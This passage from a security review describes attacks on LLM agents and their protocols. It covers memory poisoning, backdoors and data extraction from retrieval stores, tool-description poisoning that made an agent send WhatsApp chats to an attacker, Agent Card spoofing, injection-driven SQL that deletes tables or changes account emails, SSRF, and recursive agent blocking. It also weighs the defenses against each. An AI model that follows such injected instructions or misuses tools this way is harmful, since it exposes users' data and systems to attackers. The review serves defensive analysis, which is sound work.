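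Dong and colleagues had tested fuller memories themselves, with all 15 attack queries. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and on the shopping agent. The researchers suggest that questions in the first database are short and similar across patients, so records about other patients crowd out the planted ones. Existing records can protect an agent, but how well depends on what its users ask.

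For the attack to succeed, the agent must retrieve the false record from memory and act on it. In the retest, the Llama agent with six correct records accepted nearly all the planted instructions but never used the wrong patient's data when it retrieved three records. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a filter for agents' memories, measures separately how often an agent retrieves a poisoned record and how often that record then changes its behavior. The attack in *InjecMEM* (2026) targets both stages and needs only one interaction. It combines text that makes the record easy to retrieve with a command optimized to keep working in long and varied prompts.

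### Leaks of private data

Attackers can also test whether a document store contains a particular document, which is known as membership inference. The S2MIA attack does this by asking about one part of the document and comparing the answer with the rest. The test can mislead if the text is so predictable that a model could continue it without seeing the document. According to the survey, S2MIA outperformed five earlier methods and got past three defenses.

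Qi and colleagues (2024) went further and extracted the stored text itself, using injected instructions to make the model repeat the documents in its prompt. This worked on all 25 customized GPTs they tested. With 100 queries, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book word for word, but only 3% of a collection of 1,569,000 words. That 3% was still more text, about 47,000 words compared with about 32,000 from the book, so the lower percentage probably reflects the number of queries rather than better protection. Larger models leaked more readily, perhaps because they are better at following instructions.

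An eavesdropper can learn about a model's responses from encrypted traffic without sending any queries. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses. The service can send several tokens at once when the guesses are correct, but slows down when they are wrong. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Soleimani and colleagues (2025) used these patterns to infer properties of the text from ChatGPT and from a service running the open-source software vLLM. A service can hide the patterns by padding its packets or sending them at fixed intervals, but this uses more bandwidth or makes responses slower.

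### Four proposed defenses

Ferrag and colleagues propose four defenses for weights and memory but report no tests of them. The assessments of these defenses in the table are based mainly on how each attack works. The table includes the privacy attacks for completeness, although the defenses weren't designed for them.

| Attack | Signed training artifacts | Noise in memory retrieval | Canary triggers | Inspection and rollback of memory |
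| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composite backdoor | No, if the attacker signs the model | No | Possibly | No |
| Medical misinformation in training data | Only if added after collection | No | No | No |
| PoisonedRAG | No | Probably little | No | Yes, if extended to the store and someone finds the text |
| MINJA | No | Very little in one test | No | Yes, if someone finds the records |
| S2MIA | No | Possibly | No | No |
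| Text extraction | No | Probably little | No | No |
| Packet size and timing | No | No | No | No |

A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. This would stop a criminal from replacing a trusted company's model with a poisoned copy, but not the Composite Backdoor Attack, where the company is the attacker and its signature is valid. A signed training set could also contain misinformation that was on the web when the developer collected it. A signature doesn't expose a MINJA record either, because the agent wrote that record itself. Signatures would be more useful after someone discovers poisoned data, since they could help trace which developers trained models on it.

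Noise in retrieval is the only one of the four that has been tested directly against MINJA. Dong and colleagues added moderate noise to the numerical representations that their shopping agent used to find similar records, and the attack's success rate fell only from 97.8% to 95.6%. Stronger noise might push the false records out of the results, but it would also push out useful ones.

The survey also suggests differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one record can affect the output. In its basic form, if stores D and D′ differ by one record, then P(output from D) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′) for every possible set of outputs. This suits defense against S2MIA, which tries to detect a single document. It is less useful against an attacker who plants many records, because the limit for k records is e^(kε). With ε = 0.5, one record can multiply the probability of an output by up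 to about 1.6, but 15 records can multiply it by up to about 1,800. A small ε also makes it hard for the agent to use a fact that appears in only one record, such as a patient's dose.

To use canary triggers, a developer would plant a harmless backdoor, learn what the model's internal activity looks like when that backdoor is triggered, and watch for similar activity. This could detect the Composite Backdoor Attack if both backdoors work in similar ways inside the model, but the developer can't assume they do without knowing the attacker's design. PoisonedRAG and MINJA involve no backdoor in the weights. The model uses retrieved text as it normally would, so there may be no unusual activity to find.

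Inspection and rollback are the defenses best suited to MINJA, but someone must first recognize the false records. Dong and colleagues found that malicious and harmless records were too similar for a simple filter to separate. A language model told to look for claims that one patient's data is under another's name caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one hospital database. With the same instruction, it caught none on the shopping agent. With a more general warning, it caught 53 of 135 on the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital database.

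Sunil and colleagues had similar trouble with a filter that gave each new record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 records it examined, including harmless ones. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 records with perfect scores, and 54 of them were malicious. It made these errors despite a check against the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital wouldn't have. Sunil and colleagues suggest a more promising check that uses a database the agent can't change to verify any claim that a patient's data has moved. Once staff have found a false record, they can delete it or restore an earlier copy of the memory. Restoring a copy also removes any good records added since, and neither step undoes a prescription that a doctor has already written.

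Limiting which users share memory and documents would do more than any of the four. If each user has a separate memory, a MINJA attacker can corrupt only their own, unless they take over someone else's account. Separate memories do, however, prevent the agent from learning from other users' questions. Similarly, a document store can be restricted to retrieving documents that the person asking is allowed to read. An attacker could still make the model repeat those documents word for word, but would learn only what they could already read.

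## Attacks on the protocols between agents and tools

A system can enforce limits on who may read a document only if it can identify who is asking. When an agent accesses the document through MCP, or passes the task to another agent through A2A, the request must include the original requester's identity, but often it doesn't.

### One tool call and one delegation

Suppose a shop's employee asks an assistant to find a customer's order and have a shipping company's agent change the delivery date. The assistant reaches the shop's order database through MCP:

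1. The MCP client asks the server which tools it offers. The program adds the tools' descriptions to the model's prompt. A false description can mislead the model before it has called anything.
2. The model picks the order-lookup tool and writes its inputs. Injected text from an earlier step can change either.
3. The client sends the request with an access token. An attacker who steals the token can use it too.
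4. The server looks up the order, often through an account of its own. If that account can do more than the employee may do, a request can misuse it.
5. The server returns the order, which joins the prompt. A delivery note that the customer wrote could contain an injection.

The assistant then delegates the rest of the job through A2A:

1. The assistant fetches the shipping agent's Agent Card. An impostor's card could divert the task.
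2. The assistant sends a task with the order number and the new date. If the customer's note contained an injection, the assistant may pass it on.
3. The shipping agent does the work, perhaps calling its own tools or delegating parts to other agents. These can suffer the same attacks, and agents that keep delegating to one another may never finish.
4. The shipping agent sends back progress updates and a result, which join the assistant's prompt.

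In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on the first step of a tool call. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a malicious server posing as a "random fact of the day" tool ran beside a legitimate WhatsApp server. The malicious server later changed its tool description, which made the agent use the WhatsApp tool, already approved by the user, to send the user's conversations to the attacker's number.

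A client can guard against this by saving the approved description and asking the user to approve it again if it changes. But MCP lets servers change their tools for ordinary reasons, so somebody still has to judge whether a change is harmless.

### The fourteen threats

The table regroups the matrix that Ferrag and colleagues compiled in version 1. A nonce is a value that a sender uses only once. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection use certificates to prove their identity.

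| Group | Threat | Protocols | Proposed mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Prompt injection | All four | Input sanitization, strict checks of prompts and message formats |
| Content | Supply-chain and metadata poisoning | All four | Code signing, integrity monitoring |
| Content | Schema poisoning (false rules for message formats) | ACP | Signed schemas, strict enforcement |
| Content | Cross-agent prompt injection | A2A, ANP | Input isolation, validation by each agent |
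| Identity | Token theft and replay | All four | Short-lived tokens, nonces or timestamps, mutual TLS |
| Identity | Interception | All four | Mutual TLS, end-to-end encryption |
| Identity | Message replay | All four | Nonces or timestamps, unique message IDs |
| Discovery | Agent discovery spoofing | A2A, ANP | Signed responses, authenticated discovery |
| Discovery | Rogue agent registration | A2A, ANP | Lists of approved agents, strict onboarding |
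| Discovery | Peer discovery poisoning | ANP | Trust anchors, mutual authentication |
| Authorization | Insecure configuration | All four | Secure defaults, audits, minimal privileges |
| Authorization | Capability escalation | ANP, ACP | Detailed access lists, checks at run time |
| Authorization | Credential theft through proxy abuse | MCP, ANP, ACP | Tokens tied to one recipient, explicit delegation checks |
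| Availability | Denial of service | All four | Rate limits, circuit breakers |

Ferrag and colleagues judged 13 of the 14 threats applicable to ANP, more than for any other protocol, although version 1 barely describes ANP. They listed ten each for A2A and ACP and eight for MCP. These counts don't show which protocol is the most dangerous, because they reflect judgments of which threats could apply, and the survey cites no experiments on ANP or ACP.

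### Stolen tokens, confused deputies and false cards

A server usually accepts an access token from anyone who presents it. If the shop's assistant also connects to a malicious weather server and sends it a token that the order server accepts, the weather server's owner can use the token to read the shop's orders. WorkOS explains that MCP now requires clients to specify which server a token is for, so the order server can reject tokens meant for another server.

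This doesn't help if a thief takes the order server's own token, for example from a log. A short token lifetime limits the damage, and mutual TLS can prevent that damage if the token is tied to the client's certificate, because the thief lacks the matching private key. A nonce alone protects much less, because it stops someone from resending a captured message, such as an order for a refund, but not from using a stolen token to write new messages with new nonces.

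In a confused deputy attack, the attacker gets a program to use authority that the attacker lacks, without having to steal anything. If the order server's account can also read the payroll, an employee might see salary data by asking the assistant for it. The request carries a valid token for the right server, so tying tokens to recipients doesn't stop the attack. The server has to identify the person the request is for and check that person's permissions.

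The matrix labels this "credential theft" and leaves out A2A, where the problem may be hardest to solve. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks whose token arrives at the final system after one agent has delegated to another. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the cloud data company Eon report that A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking. The shipping agent would be able to identify the shop's assistant as the sender, but not the employee who made the request.

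Agent Card spoofing targets the step where an assistant chooses which agent to use. The attacker publishes a card with the shipping company's name, a suitable list of skills and a web address they control. If the assistant trusts the card, it sends the customer's details to that address. The attacker can then return a false confirmation or a result containing a prompt injection.

A2A lets publishers sign their cards but doesn't require it. Even with a signed card, the assistant must already know which key belongs to the shipping company. Otherwise, it could accept a false card that a fraudster signed with a different key.

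### A database tool that runs any command

Ferrag and colleagues illustrate the danger of unchecked tool inputs with a short program that passes a user's text to a database tool. The text is in SQL, the language used to send commands to most databases. The harmless version retrieves the user whose ID is 123, while the malicious version adds a command that deletes the whole table of users. Ferrag and colleagues describe this as a critical vulnerability in the MCP TypeScript SDK, the official toolkit for writing MCP software in TypeScript.

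The code in the Ferrag et al. survey would not run with the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript toolkit as documented. It creates an `McpClient` and calls `invoke`, whereas *MCP TypeScript SDK* documents a class named `Client` and a method named `callTool`. The official example that Glama reproduces also imports its components from different files than the survey's code does.

But a correct program would have the same problem, because the toolkit is supposed to deliver the text unchanged. The flaw is in the server, which runs any SQL it receives through an account that can delete tables. In classic SQL injection, a program expects a piece of data, such as an ID, and the database treats part of it as a command. Here, even the harmless input is a complete command, so there is no boundary between data and commands for a sanitizer to protect. A safer tool would accept only the ID and put it into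 a fixed query.

Fixed queries are too limited for a chatbot that has to answer varied questions about a database. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested such chatbots on a mock job site, with a database account that could read and change everything. They ran each attack 30 times with GPT-3.5. Without added restrictions, the chatbot deleted tables, altered records and revealed users' details every time. Instructions in the prompt not to change data or read other users' data never stopped the attacks.

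In another attack, the attacker hid instructions in a job posting. When a user asked about the available jobs, the chatbot changed the email address on a victim's account to the attacker's and then answered the question normally. The attack always worked on chatbots that could run several queries per question, but it was impossible on those limited to one.

Pedro and colleagues tested seven models in all. Five were reliable enough to run both kinds of chatbot, and all five were vulnerable, although GPT-4 resisted the attack on the email address. They then tried four defenses with GPT-3.5 on a bookstore application:

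| Defense | How it works | What it stopped | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database permissions | The chatbot's account can only read | Deleted tables, altered records, the email change | Reading private data, manipulated answers |
| Query rewriting | Software limits each query to records the user may see | Reading other users' data | Unauthorized changes, manipulated answers |
| Preloaded data | The program puts the user's own records in the prompt in advance | Reading other users' data | Unauthorized changes, and prompts too long for large records |
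| Second model as guard | A model checks query results for injections | Manipulated answers, the email change | Attacks that fool the guard |

In the survey's example, permissions work better than sanitization because a read-only account can't delete a table, no matter what text arrives. As *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out, an attacker can also make the request in ordinary language and leave the model to write the SQL, so a filter that looks for database commands in the prompt may find none.

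Unlike read-only access, query rewriting protects secrets. It took less than 2 milliseconds on average, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the guard. Pedro and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapted to the defenses, which matters most for the guard because it is itself a language model.

### One mistake at five organizations

A tool that fetches web addresses can be misused in a similar way. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to a system the attacker can't reach directly, such as one inside a company's network. The server acts as a confused deputy, but the survey's matrix has no row for SSRF.

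Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed the same flaw in their MCP servers. At JPMorgan, one tool checked addresses against an approved list, while a related tool fetched any address it received. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five cases and said that five US federal servers still had unresolved findings.

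The official NVD record, *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), confirms the flaw in Google's database toolbox. The toolbox cleaned its inputs but followed redirects without checking where they led. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10.

Mohiuddin's original argument was broader. His May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), describes attackers who enter through one protocol and exploit trust between agents to gain powers in another. He lists the steps of the attack in an Internet-Draft published under the name Syed (2026), *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*: injected text makes an agent misuse an MCP tool, the agent delegates to a second agent, and the second agent acts with the first one's authority.

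The five repairs show that separate teams make the same mistake with web addresses. All five flaws were in MCP servers, so they don't show an attacker moving from MCP into A2A. They also don't show how common the mistake is. A better measure of that is BlueRock Security's finding, reported by CloudSEK, that 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers were vulnerable to SSRF.

Syed recommends checking an address at the moment of connection, because a name that resolved to a harmless address during an earlier check can later resolve to an internal one. He also recommends restricting the server's network access with controls outside its code, so that the restriction still applies if a developer checks the address in one tool but forgets to in another.

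### Injected text from a trusted agent

Suppose a customer's delivery note contains an injection, and the shop's assistant includes the note in the task it sends to the shipping agent. Mutual TLS confirms that the message came from the assistant and that nobody changed it in transit. The Agent Cards are genuine and signed. Every check succeeds because the assistant did send the text, but the shipping agent also needs to know that a customer wrote part of it.

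The Eon engineers found that A2A didn't carry enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. The defense proposed in the matrix is for each agent to isolate and validate its inputs, which has the usual weaknesses of filters. Ferrag and colleagues warn that attackers can gradually change an injection as it moves between agents so that it gets past each agent's filter. The shipping company would be safer if it limited what the shop's assistant can request. An injection could then change a delivery date, but it couldn't redirect a parcel or issue a refund.

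In a contagious recursive blocking (Corba) attack, an agent receives an instruction that leads it to involve other agents, which do the same in turn, and the system uses up its resources on work that never ends. If each agent passed the instruction to three others, the fifth round alone would produce 3⁵ = 243 messages. Safety training offers little protection because the instruction looks harmless.

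According to Ferrag and colleagues, Corba disrupted groups of agents built with the AutoGen and Camel frameworks, even when the agents were connected in different ways. Its inventors tested no concrete defense. Because the tests used these frameworks, the results show a weakness in such groups rather than a specific flaw in A2A.

The matrix lists rate limits and circuit breakers, which cut off a failing or overloaded component, as defenses. A limit on each agent could fail to stop Corba if every agent sends only a few messages. A limit on the total work caused by one user's request would be more effective. Ordinary software would have to enforce it, and every agent would have to pass on the same request number.

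### How common the weaknesses are

Good measurements of attacks through the protocols are scarce. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports a 78.3% attack success rate when one agent was connected to five MCP servers. He attributes the figure to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 but links to another company's blog, and he doesn't name the models or attacks. Syed cites high success rates from MCPTox, a benchmark that used production servers, but gives no figures.

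Other researchers have counted exposed servers. Censys found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in April 2026 (Kale, 2026, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*). Knostic separately found 1,862 servers and checked 119 by hand. CloudSEK reports that all 119 showed their lists of tools to anyone. Letting anyone see the tools is less serious than letting anyone run them, and some servers are meant to be public.

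Hyrax (2026) cites a survey by Astrix Security in which only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access without sharing passwords. However, servers that run only on the user's own computer may not need OAuth.

Supply-chain attacks have already occurred outside demonstrations. CloudSEK identifies postmark-mcp, a software package with a backdoor discovered in September 2025, as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in real use. Public server directories may not catch the next malicious server. According to CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments*, nine of eleven directories accepted a malicious test server without review.

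By March 2026, MCP had more than 30 entries in the CVE register of software flaws and A2A had none, according to SnailSploit. This is weak evidence that A2A is safer. The register mainly lists flaws in particular products, so it could easily omit a flaw in the protocol's design, such as how easily someone can publish a false agent card. Researchers may also have examined MCP more closely.

### What the specifications now require

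MCP's rules on authorization have changed considerably since its launch. Dhamsania lists the main changes:

| Revision | Change |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must specify which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves, through a published metadata document |
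| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server issued a response |

The June 2025 revision of MCP required tying tokens to their recipients. Version 1 of the survey, released eleven days later, recommends the same measure without mentioning that MCP already required it. Syed's statement a year later that MCP has no binding security requirements is too strong.

The July 2026 check prevents a client that uses several login services from mistaking one service's response for another's, but it leaves a gap when an authorization server omits the issuer's name. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, clients must check the name when it is present. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) only recommends that servers include it.

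The same revision removed sessions and the opening exchange between client and server. Each request now carries the information the server needs, as Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains, which makes large services easier to run. Syed had recommended that servers refuse tool calls until the opening exchange is complete, and the revision made that advice obsolete within two months.

Servers can now track work in progress with handles, which are strings passed through the conversation. Kale warns that an attacker could use an injection to read or plant a handle. A server can prevent misuse by checking that the handle in each request belongs to the person making the request, but developers have to build this check themselves. Meiri, a researcher at the security company Akamai, likewise concludes that the revision removes some old risks but leaves developers responsible for important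 boundaries.

New protocol rules also don't protect connections that use an older revision. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) describes another flaw in Google's database toolbox, which affected users who still connected under the original 2024 revision.

ACP may not need new rules. *MCP, A2A, and ACP Are Not Three Flavors of the Same Thing* (claudenews, 2026) relays a report that ACP has merged with A2A and that its development is winding down, though the commentator had not verified this. If the report is correct, the matrix's row on schema poisoning, which applies only to ACP, is mostly of historical interest.

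### Longer-term proposals

Ferrag and colleagues propose dynamic trust management, in which programs negotiate temporary permissions as they work. The shop's assistant could receive access to one order for five minutes instead of permanent access to all of them. This would limit the damage from a stolen token or an injection, provided that the model doesn't set its own permissions, since an injected model would request more access. Software outside the model should set the limits based on the employee's request and role, and a person should approve anything beyond them. The survey's version would grant permissions without human involvement, which seems unwise for payments or private records.

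Provenance tracking, which records where each piece of information came from, would address cross-agent injection more directly. But models rewrite what they read. If the assistant summarizes an order that includes a customer's note, the software can't easily tell which words in the summary came from the note. Treating the whole summary as untrusted is cautious, but after a few delegations nearly everything would be labeled untrusted. CaMeL reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. A similar system for A2A would need every participating company to preserve the labels.

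Formal verification can prove exact properties of a protocol, such as that a server never accepts a token meant for another server. The new handles would be a good subject for it, since "only the person who started a task can continue it" is a precise rule. But a proof about the protocol doesn't cover mistakes in the software that uses it, such as the flaw in how Google's toolbox followed redirects. Ferrag and colleagues also want agents to verify one another's "alignment" before delegating, but nobody has an exact test for that.

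Ferrag et al. also suggest storing audit trails on a blockchain or similar ledger. Each record would include a hash, a short code computed from the new message and the previous hash: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ). Changing an old message would change every later hash, so anyone with a trusted copy of the latest one could detect it. This could help the shop and the shipping company settle a dispute about who requested a delivery, since neither would have to trust the other's logs. Within one company, an ordinary log with hashes stored elsewhere would provide most of the benefit at lower cost. Either kind of log would preserve injected messages as faithfully as genuine ones, and customer data would be harder to delete from a permanent ledger.
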